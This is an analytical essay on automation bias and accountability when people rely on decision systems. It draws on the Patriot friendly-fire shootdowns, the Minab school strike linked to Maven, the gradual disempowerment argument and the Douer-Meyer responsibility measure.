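### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was meant to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. Patriot's rules for choosing targets were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army therefore advised against using the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s.

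That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each step themselves. Hawley thinks this experience made the Army complacent. It kept using the automatic mode while cutting training and relying on less experienced crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but it had no effect.

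On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the unit appeared to be under attack and its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British defence ministry's inquiry, cited in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

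A Patriot crew that doubted the system's classification of an aircraft had very little time and few good ways to check it. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a radio query to show that they are friendly. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's version of this technology performed poorly and that the problem had already appeared in training exercises.

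Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, so the pilot fired a missile at the Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. By then some commanders wanted someone to check again before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

The second fatal shootdown happened under this arrangement, about a week after the F-16 incident. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle told the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the place where its target should have been, its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot.

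This second case is weak evidence about why people follow a system, because the officer didn't realise that the order amounted to permission to fire. A crew that hesitates prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. The standby arrangement looked safer, but one order was enough to let the system fire.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed the system, which was not foolish given the system's record. Hawley's earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that campaign, of which nine were successes against ballistic missiles and two were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. (Ding gets three errors in 12 by including the F-16.) A crew that thinks wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad should hold fire only if the target is more likely than not to be friendly, and two errors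 in 11 is just 18%. Eleven cases are too few to measure accuracy well, and the crew couldn't have known the final count. But even exact knowledge of the system's past accuracy would have been less useful to the crew than a reliable way to identify the aircraft in front of it.

### A crew that could only agree

Hawley concluded that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Patriot crews had the authority to stop a shot, but their training was mostly rote drills, and the Army had taught them to trust the system without question. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such weapons but did not clearly define it. In Hawley's experience, people considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the controls.

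The Army Research Laboratory team that examined the shootdowns in 2004 found automation bias among the crews, meaning that they trusted the machine more than its reliability warranted. The general who requested the study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods, and Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise reliably.

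Time pressure and trust in the system both contributed here. A crew with a minute to decide needs to know in advance which classifications to doubt, and these crews had learned to trust them all. More time would have helped only a crew that knew what to look for.

Commanders' behavior after the Tornado shootdown also suggests that trust had been important. After seeing the system's error, some units relied on it less and put their launchers on standby, as one would expect of people who had trusted it. They may also have feared blame for a second shootdown, but that fear would have made them less likely to follow the system.

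### Decisions made years earlier

Ding argues that the main faults were in how the Army bought Patriot's software. Its contractor, Raytheon, followed the waterfall model, in which the customer writes the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it.

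Patriot had failed in a similar way in 1991, when it did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision if the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long. Watching a unit at work might have corrected that assumption.

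Other researchers explain such accidents differently. Some argue that accidents are unavoidable in systems so complex and fast that small faults combine in unexpected ways. This explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the false track came from an unusual interaction between radars, while the mistake about the Tornado was a known one. Others expect fewer accidents in organisations with experienced staff who can depart from procedure when something seems wrong. The Patriot units plainly weren't like that, but Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference with so little time and information.

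Hawley gives more weight to the crews' expertise, and the fixes made after 2003 support both views. The Army changed the software by adding a control called Weapon Safe, which makes holding fire the default again by requiring operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. But according to Armed Forces Journal, design changes kept requiring more training, because crews had to learn new ways of using the system. In later tests, crews still made similar errors when events departed from the script.

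A poor display can be deadly even when the software's data are accurate. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, as Ding recounts, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so controllers had to compare successive readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems, had pushed in the 1970s for the display to show the direction of change. Another possible explanation is that Aegis had automatically given the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, so the crew was reading data for the wrong plane. Both explanations involve the display, which an investigator would miss by asking only whether the crew had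 deferred to the software.

The four case studies show that an inquiry limited to the last minute before an accident will miss earlier causes. The official report on the Vincennes, for example, mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. The case studies can't show how often the waterfall model causes accidents, because many systems built the same way have had none.

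### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. In the Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) attributes the attack to the United States and calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

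Much less is known about why it happened. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July it had not released the results and had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN.

The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises it. The officials described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts that included the office responsible for protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. The Ukrainian news site Focus identifies the AI system as Maven. Bloomberg also reported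 that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated data. Erfan's headline goes further than Bloomberg's account, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has published no finding that AI was to blame.

| Who | Position on responsibility |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Blamed Iran before the US investigation was close to finished |
| Officials cited by Bloomberg | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |
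| Palantir | Denied that its software was at fault |
| David Petraeus, a retired US general | A human made the final decision |
| US military | Had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September |

Petraeus's point is consistent with what the officials told Bloomberg. A person can make the final decision and still depend on information that nobody has checked, like the buyer in the trolley factory who relied on a wrong wheel count. An officer who compared a target's coordinates with the system's records would find that they matched, even if the building had since become a school.

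If staff did expect Maven to flag old data, they will have taken the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. How much it should have reassured them depends on whether the software would have flagged a problem. A target based on ten-year-old information might have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the software flags 90% of such errors and never raises a false alarm, the absence of a warning reduces that chance to about 1%, which is below the 2% threshold for holding off, so staff could approve the strike. If the software doesn't check dates at all, the chance is still 10% and they should hold off. Staff therefore needed to know which of these was true of Maven before relying on the absence of a warning.

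Bloomberg's account supports both trust and lack of time as reasons for the deference, but doesn't distinguish between them. Staff may have skipped a check because they believed Maven had done it, or because the people who used to do it had gone. The review, once released, could settle this if it shows whether anyone knew how old the information was. Until then, nobody outside the military can tell what Maven displayed about the school or how long anyone looked at it.

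*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said in March that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The term "semi-autonomous" fits Patriot better than Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. The distinction also matters legally, because the definition of an autonomous weapon in talks at the United Nations covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, which would exclude Maven.

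*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could do this well, because comparing the dates of thousands of images is tedious for people. But a second program that relies on the same outdated images will repeat the first one's mistakes, and staff may be reassured when the two programs' results match.

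### Maven's record in Somalia

A good record would strengthen the case for following Maven, but the Pentagon doesn't publish Maven's record, so Airwars tried to estimate the system's effects from outside. Project Maven, the programme behind the system, began using computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared the alleged US strikes it had recorded there in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

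| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the other 19 or so deaths came from a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, that increase could be due to chance.

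The comparison also can't show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) says that reported strikes increased dramatically afterwards. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, a better test would compare those nine months with the period that followed.

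Airwars also depends on reports from a country where several forces carry out air strikes. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for inclusion may lead trackers to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, although the US has sometimes passed off its covert strikes as someone else's. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI. The Intercept published the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which gets the order of events right but may lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise.

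Manson's book reports that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The figures are also old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the version in use in 2026 is.

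The military argues that Maven finds more targets and finds them sooner. The rise in strikes in Somalia is consistent with that aim, and a commander trying to weaken an armed group might count it as a success. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to deterrence and "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Better detection could help staff notice civilians near a target. But Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, and if faster targeting leads to more strikes, more civilians will die overall unless deaths per strike fall enough to offset the increase. The Pentagon could test whether Maven protects civilians by comparing strikes made with and without it under the same rules.

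### Experience with AI and the wish for cover

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects trust in it, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is less simple than the one the Patriot crews might suggest, in which people who know more about AI trust it less.

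A short course might therefore take a soldier from too little trust to too much. This fits Hawley's complaint that the Army trained crews to operate Patriot without teaching them when it fails. But the study's participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's knowledge of AI instead of assigning it at random, so people who had chosen to learn about AI may have differed in other ways.

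There is much less evidence that commanders followed these systems to protect themselves. Trump's accusation against Iran and the delayed intelligence review may show that officials wanted to avoid blame after the Minab strike, but neither is evidence of why anyone approved it. In Somalia the motive would have been fairly weak, because officers would have expected little blame for a bad strike. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Manson adds that the risks of making a mistake there were lower.

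The Minab investigators could still look for that motive. If officers had to explain rejecting a target but not approving one, or if superiors judged them by how many targets they cleared, approval would have been safer for them personally. Messages showing that an officer doubted the school's listing but approved it anyway would be stronger evidence, if the officer had time to raise the doubt.

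## How narrow systems come to decide more than they were built for

The US Army first relied on the Patriot missile system's automatic mode as an emergency measure, but it became normal practice. Office systems can take on more decisions in a similar way, through small changes that each save somebody time. A director who approved software to provide advice may find a few years later that it decides most cases, even though nobody proposed giving it that role.

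### Five ways a system's reach grows

A recommendation can become the default with no change to the software. Poland's profiling algorithm was only meant to advise job-centre clerks, but many offices treated its result as final.

A filter determines which options people see. Many employers use software to discard job applications before a recruiter reads them. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of the employers, 88% agreed that their process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. This is a measure of what executives believed, and it would be hard to check because nobody interviews the people the software removes. Recruiters can't overrule a rejection they never see, so counting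 overrides won't show how many qualified candidates the software rejects.

Summaries filter information too. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst's assessment that passes through an AI summary and a manager's briefing before an executive approves it. The analyst's assumptions and doubts can disappear along the way, even if everyone does their own part well. If a warning has an 80% chance of being kept in each of four rewrites, it reaches the executive about 41% of the time. Hill offers no data to support the theory, but a company could test it by tracing the warnings in twenty old reports.

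People may also reuse a score for a purpose its designers never tested. Lenders developed credit scores to predict whether people would repay loans. In the 1990s US insurers began to price car insurance with similar scores, calculated from the same credit records. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that the scores predicted claims, though Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among those with low scores.

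Employers had less evidence for their use of credit records. In a 2010 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, 60% of employers said they checked the credit reports of at least some applicants. That year a representative of TransUnion, which sells these reports, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. Oregon then restricted their use by employers.

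A system also comes to decide more when the staff who could do the work by hand leave, even if nobody is dismissed. The Swedish payments company Klarna largely stopped hiring in 2023, and in early 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna could do that fairly easily because many people know how to answer customers' questions, but a company that has lost its only experienced planners may find nobody to replace them.

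Finally, other work may come to depend on a system's output, which makes the system slow to replace. In December 2019 the High Court in London found that early versions of Horizon, the accounting system behind the Post Office prosecutions, had not been remotely robust. Five years later the Post Office was still using a newer version, because thousands of branches needed it to take payments and keep accounts.

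### One loan score after all five changes

The bank with the haulage customer could go through all of these changes. Suppose it receives 12,000 loan applications a year, divided among eight credit managers who spend an hour on each. At first, the software's score is one of many figures in the file.

| Change | What happens at the bank | Who could reverse it | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
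| Default | Managers must write a justification for departing from the score, but not for following it | The head of risk | A new form |
| Filter | The software refuses every company scoring under 40 without showing anyone the file | The head of risk | An hour of a manager's time for each refused file |
| Reuse | The bank's insurance arm starts using the score to price cover for lorries | The head of insurance | A test against past claims, and perhaps new prices |
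| Staff leave | Reviews now take ten minutes, so the bank doesn't replace six of the eight managers | The chief executive | Six salaries, or £360,000 a year at £60,000 each, and the time to train people |
| Dependence | Loan brokers' websites and the bank's own financial planning take in the score automatically | The board, together with the brokers | Rebuilding each connection, perhaps with lending suspended |

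Until the second change, a manager who knew about the haulage company's new contract could have approved its overdraft. After that change, the company is refused because of its 36 points, and no manager sees the file. Each change also moves the power to reverse it further from the people who know individual customers. The board could withdraw the score, but it has probably never heard of the haulage company.

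Later changes make earlier ones harder to undo. If 30% of applicants score under 40, reading their files would take 3,600 hours a year. Once ten-minute reviews became normal, eight managers could have spared that time. The two who remain can spare about 1,800 hours, enough to read half the files.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) proposes giving software more authority only where people can check its decisions well and undo them easily. The bank should apply the same test to its decision to delegate. If the head of risk could withdraw the score in an afternoon when the bank approved it, the bank should review that approval once withdrawing the score would stop it from lending.

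### How far AI had spread in management by late 2026

Some of the best figures come from UK finance, because regulators there have repeatedly surveyed firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced with the FCA, reported that 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. In another 24%, people oversaw the critical decisions, according to Tech Monitor.

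The next survey, published on 26 October 2026, asked about AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
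| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

Both surveys report a figure of 2%, but the two figures can't show a trend because the surveys counted different things. The 2024 figure is a share of all AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and amounts to about two of them. A firm with one highly autonomous agent and 99 ordinary AI tools would count as 1 use in 100 by the first method and as a whole firm by the second.

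Another survey seems to contradict them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or 58% of the total, gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The samples differ, but the results probably conflict mainly because "autonomy" had different meanings in the surveys. An agent that pays any invoice under £500 without asking might count as autonomous in one survey and as acting within preset rules in the other.

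The 46% of firms with rule-bound agents matter more than the 2% for tracking how a system's reach grows, because a firm could raise that invoice limit from £500 to £50,000 and still give the regulators the same answer.

Firms seem cautious about the most consequential actions. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report that 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) summarises. "AI" here presumably means newer models, since the industry has let older kinds of algorithm trade unsupervised for decades. People may stop thinking of software as AI once they are used to it, so a survey about AI could miss some of the systems with the most authority.

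The firms' controls are weaker than their caution suggests. While 94% had company-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A supplier's update could therefore change what a bank's software decides without anyone at the bank choosing the change. The FCA similarly warned in its November 2026 guidance that some agent products might evolve until they needed authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

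Evidence from other industries is thinner. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2025 survey by the consultancy PwC, in which 79% of 308 US managers said their companies already used agents. That figure doesn't show what the agents decide. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) notes that most studies measure people's intentions or self-reported use of AI. Few observe whether people act on its advice without checking it.

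### What product managers won't delegate

Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, asked Microsoft's product managers, who plan software products and coordinate the people who build them, how they decide what to hand over to generative AI. Between April and June 2025, the researchers sent a survey to 5,111 product managers, received 885 replies and interviewed 15 people.

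Among those who didn't manage staff, 62% used AI daily or almost daily, mostly to draft and summarise documents. They handed over work with little at stake but hesitated over product specifications, for which others would hold them responsible. One wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Another had AI write a newsletter but still felt accountable for it because it went out under their name. Some also kept work they saw as central to their profession; a former journalist, for example, refused to let AI dilute their writing.

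A system's reach can grow even when managers refuse to delegate accountability. Most of the managers who described their own use of AI said it helped them evaluate employees' performance, for example by finding patterns in colleagues' feedback. The manager still signs the review, but the AI has influenced which comments stand out. Another manager built an agent to improve writing for executives and asks staff to run their work through it before review. This saves the manager time, but it also means the manager no longer sees the staff's first drafts.

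Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages employees to use them, so these product managers probably delegate more than most. A quarter of those who managed staff mentioned pressure from leaders to increase use. One employee said they had no choice. The most common barrier, cited by 47% of those who didn't manage staff, was poor or inaccurate output. Better models weaken that objection but not the one about accountability.

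### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning from organisations to whole societies, and argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power.

1. Economies and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work.
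2. As AI gets better and cheaper, competition pushes companies and governments to give it more work and more decisions. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend that money on shaping laws and public opinion.
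5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change the outcome.

Competition could plausibly push companies to drop human checks even where the checks are worth their cost. Suppose checking an AI's decisions costs a company £2 million a year and prevents a failure that would cost £60 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The check prevents an average of £3 million in losses a year, more than it costs, so the company should keep it. But a rival that drops the check has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, in which case it will be £20 million better off. Investors who look only at results may well prefer the rival. High-frequency trading shows how strong such pressure can be when speed decides who makes money, but most lending and hiring decisions don't depend on being fastest.

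Choices that make sense for each company can also do harm in combination. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. If recruiters at five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and their errors are independent, only about 3 in 10,000 suitable applicants will be rejected by all five. If the employers all switch to the same software, which wrongly rejects 15% and rejects the same applicants for every employer, that number rises to 1,500 in 10,000, even though each employer has become more accurate.

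It is less certain that delegating decisions leads to losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a bank can let software make every loan decision and remain in control, provided it notices bad results and can change course. The bank loses control if it refuses every company scoring under 40 and never learns which ones would have repaid. The paper adds that losing control at a low level needn't mean losing it at a higher one, but that AI far below superintelligence can cause loss of control.

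Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to invest less in people even before AI can fully replace them, and some evidence suggests this is already happening. A Stanford study of US payroll data, cited by Sisodia, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other groups after generative AI became widespread. Hiring fewer junior staff now could leave companies with fewer experienced managers later. But the study wasn't specific to management, and employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer young people.

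*Why do we need social singularity?*, a reply from August 2026, objects to the mechanisms in such scenarios and identifies an assumption they share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI has kept improving since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but two years of improvement is little evidence that it will continue for the decades their argument may need. Their claim that institutions will neglect people they don't need is also hard to test because, as they acknowledge, no society has yet done without human work.

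### When organisations withdraw a system

Another reply is that organisations abandon systems that fail. In November 2021 the US property company Zillow announced that it would close its business of buying and reselling homes, which relied on an algorithm to forecast prices. It had just written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, and it cut about 25% of its staff. Closing the business was expensive, but it shows that a company can give up a system central to its plans.

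Zillow bore the loss itself and could see it in its accounts within months. Organizations take longer to withdraw a system when the harm falls on outsiders. From 2016 Australia's government used a largely automated scheme called Robodebt to demand money back from welfare recipients. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while on benefits. People complained almost immediately, but the government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it faced a court case. It later agreed to refund A$721 million.

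These cases count against part of the disempowerment argument. Owners withdraw a failing system when the failure hurts them, or when courts and voters can force them to act. But Kulveit and colleagues also worry about systems that succeed by their owners' measures while serving other people badly, and owners have no reason to withdraw those. Their argument is therefore better supported as a warning about particular organisations than as a forecast for humanity, because how systems grow is well documented, but the claim that this growth becomes irreversible everywhere is still conjecture.

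### Measurable signs of growth

An organisation can look for growth in its own records long before withdrawal becomes difficult.

| Sign | How to measure it | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Falling override rate | Overrides per 1,000 cases each month | The software has become more accurate |
| Shrinking review time | Minutes between opening a file and deciding | The cases are easier or the display is clearer |
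| New uses without a new test | Compare a list of everyone who receives the output with a list of tests | The new use is almost identical to the old one |
| No working manual fallback | Switch the software off for a day and count the cases staff complete | The cases can safely wait |

The bank can check whether better software explains a fall in overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the manager was right and the software wrong in 80 cases. If the software improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, there are still 40 such cases. A manager who used to overrule it 60 times might reasonably overrule it 30 times. If overrides drop to five and the average review has shrunk from an hour to two minutes, the manager has probably stopped checking.

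A filter can distort both measures. Once the software refuses low-scoring companies by itself, the managers see fewer doubtful files, so they will overrule it less and work faster even if they are as careful as before. The bank should also record the share of applications that no person sees.

The fallback test gives the clearest result. The bank receives about 48 applications each working day, but with the software off, its two remaining managers could assess only about 13 by hand. The backlog would grow by about 35 applications a day, and the bank would soon have to stop accepting new ones or go back to software it might no longer trust.

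## Making managers answerable for following as well as for overruling

After the bank's changes, its two remaining credit managers would each decide about 17 applications a day, at ten minutes a file, while the software refused the rest. If an approved company later defaulted, a manager's name would be on the decision. The manager's share of the blame should depend partly on how much of the decision they actually made.

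### Measuring a manager's share of the decision

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's share by asking how unpredictable their choices remain to someone who knows what the system recommended. Their formula is

Resp(X) = H(X/Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's choice and Y is the system's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice for someone who knows nothing about the recommendation, and H(X/Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows it.

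Suppose the bank's software recommends approving half of all applications and refusing the other half, and a manager follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. Without the recommendation, an observer can only guess what the manager will do, so H(X) is 1 bit. With it, the observer will be right 95 times in 100, and the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.29 bits.

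The manager's share is 0.29 / 1, or 29%. This is more than the 5% of cases in which the manager overruled the software, because the observer can't tell in advance which cases those will be.

| Recommendations the manager follows | Manager's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

The clerks in Polish job centres, who accepted just over 99% of the computer's profiles, would have had a similarly small share.

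A manager who decided every loan by tossing a coin would score 100%, so the measure captures independence rather than skill. A bank that set targets for it would encourage managers to overrule the software at random. The measure also ignores time, so a manager with ten minutes per file gets the same score as one with an hour if both follow the software equally often. Douer and Meyer's original account, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), leaves time to later work.

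The formula measures a person's average contribution over many cases, not what they deserve. A manager with a share of 8% could still be badly at fault for approving one obviously fraudulent loan. A small share for the manager also doesn't mean that nobody is responsible, because the formula includes only the manager and the software. Whoever set the bank's cutoff at 40 points influenced every decision near it.

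### Actual and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed a system's verdict. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a bad one.

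The researchers changed the overlap to control how accurate students could be by eye. One group could be right at most about 69% of the time, and the other about 87%. Every student worked with two systems, one at each of these accuracy levels. Afterwards, the students answered questions about how much they had contributed.

| Student's best accuracy by eye | System's accuracy | Share if the student used all the information perfectly | Actual share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
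|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The gap between the ideal and actual shares was largest among the weaker students with the better system. They overestimated their ability to judge the rectangles and contributed far more than they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. An employer who praised them for taking responsibility would have been rewarding mistakes.

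Students felt more responsible when they had actually contributed more, and they judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. But their sense of responsibility seems to have depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A manager who says "it was really the software's decision" may therefore be sincere but describing their opinion of the software rather than their own contribution.

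In a second experiment, 30 students with poor eyesight for the task used two accurate systems. One weighed missed defects against false alarms the same way the students' pay did. The other almost never missed a defective item but wrongly flagged 65% of good ones. The students' share was 43% with the first system and 85% with the second, so they rightly relied less on a system whose designers had different priorities. If a bank tunes its score to avoid almost every default, even if that means rejecting many good borrowers, its managers will have more to correct, and the bank should give them more time.

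The students in these experiments had no boss and their errors harmed nobody, so the experiments can't show how people react when others blame them. They do show that pairing a person with a much better system doesn't guarantee that the person will improve the results.

### Blame without power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

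Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. In another example, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and lost control. All 228 people on board died. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the equipment and training that made those mistakes likely.

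An accountability sink leaves nobody responsible for a decision, while a moral crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person. The practical result may be the same, because punishing the operator changes neither the light nor the training.

This is a problem for the popular advice to name one human owner for each AI agent. Emma Wiles, a researcher who studies AI at work, recommends this in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* and says that the owner should answer for whatever the agent does wrong. She has good reason to want a clear rule. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, some of whom reviewed work presented as coming from an AI "employee". Those managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility to individual people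 and 8 points more to the AI.

PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that managers who reviewed the AI "employee's" work were also 44% more likely than the others to pass it on for further review instead of checking it themselves. A second opinion can be sensible, but it fails if the second reviewer assumes the first has read the document. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that employees were becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. The drop in errors found supports the claim that they were becoming lazier better than it supports the explanation, because people can also read less carefully when they expect a colleague's work to be good.

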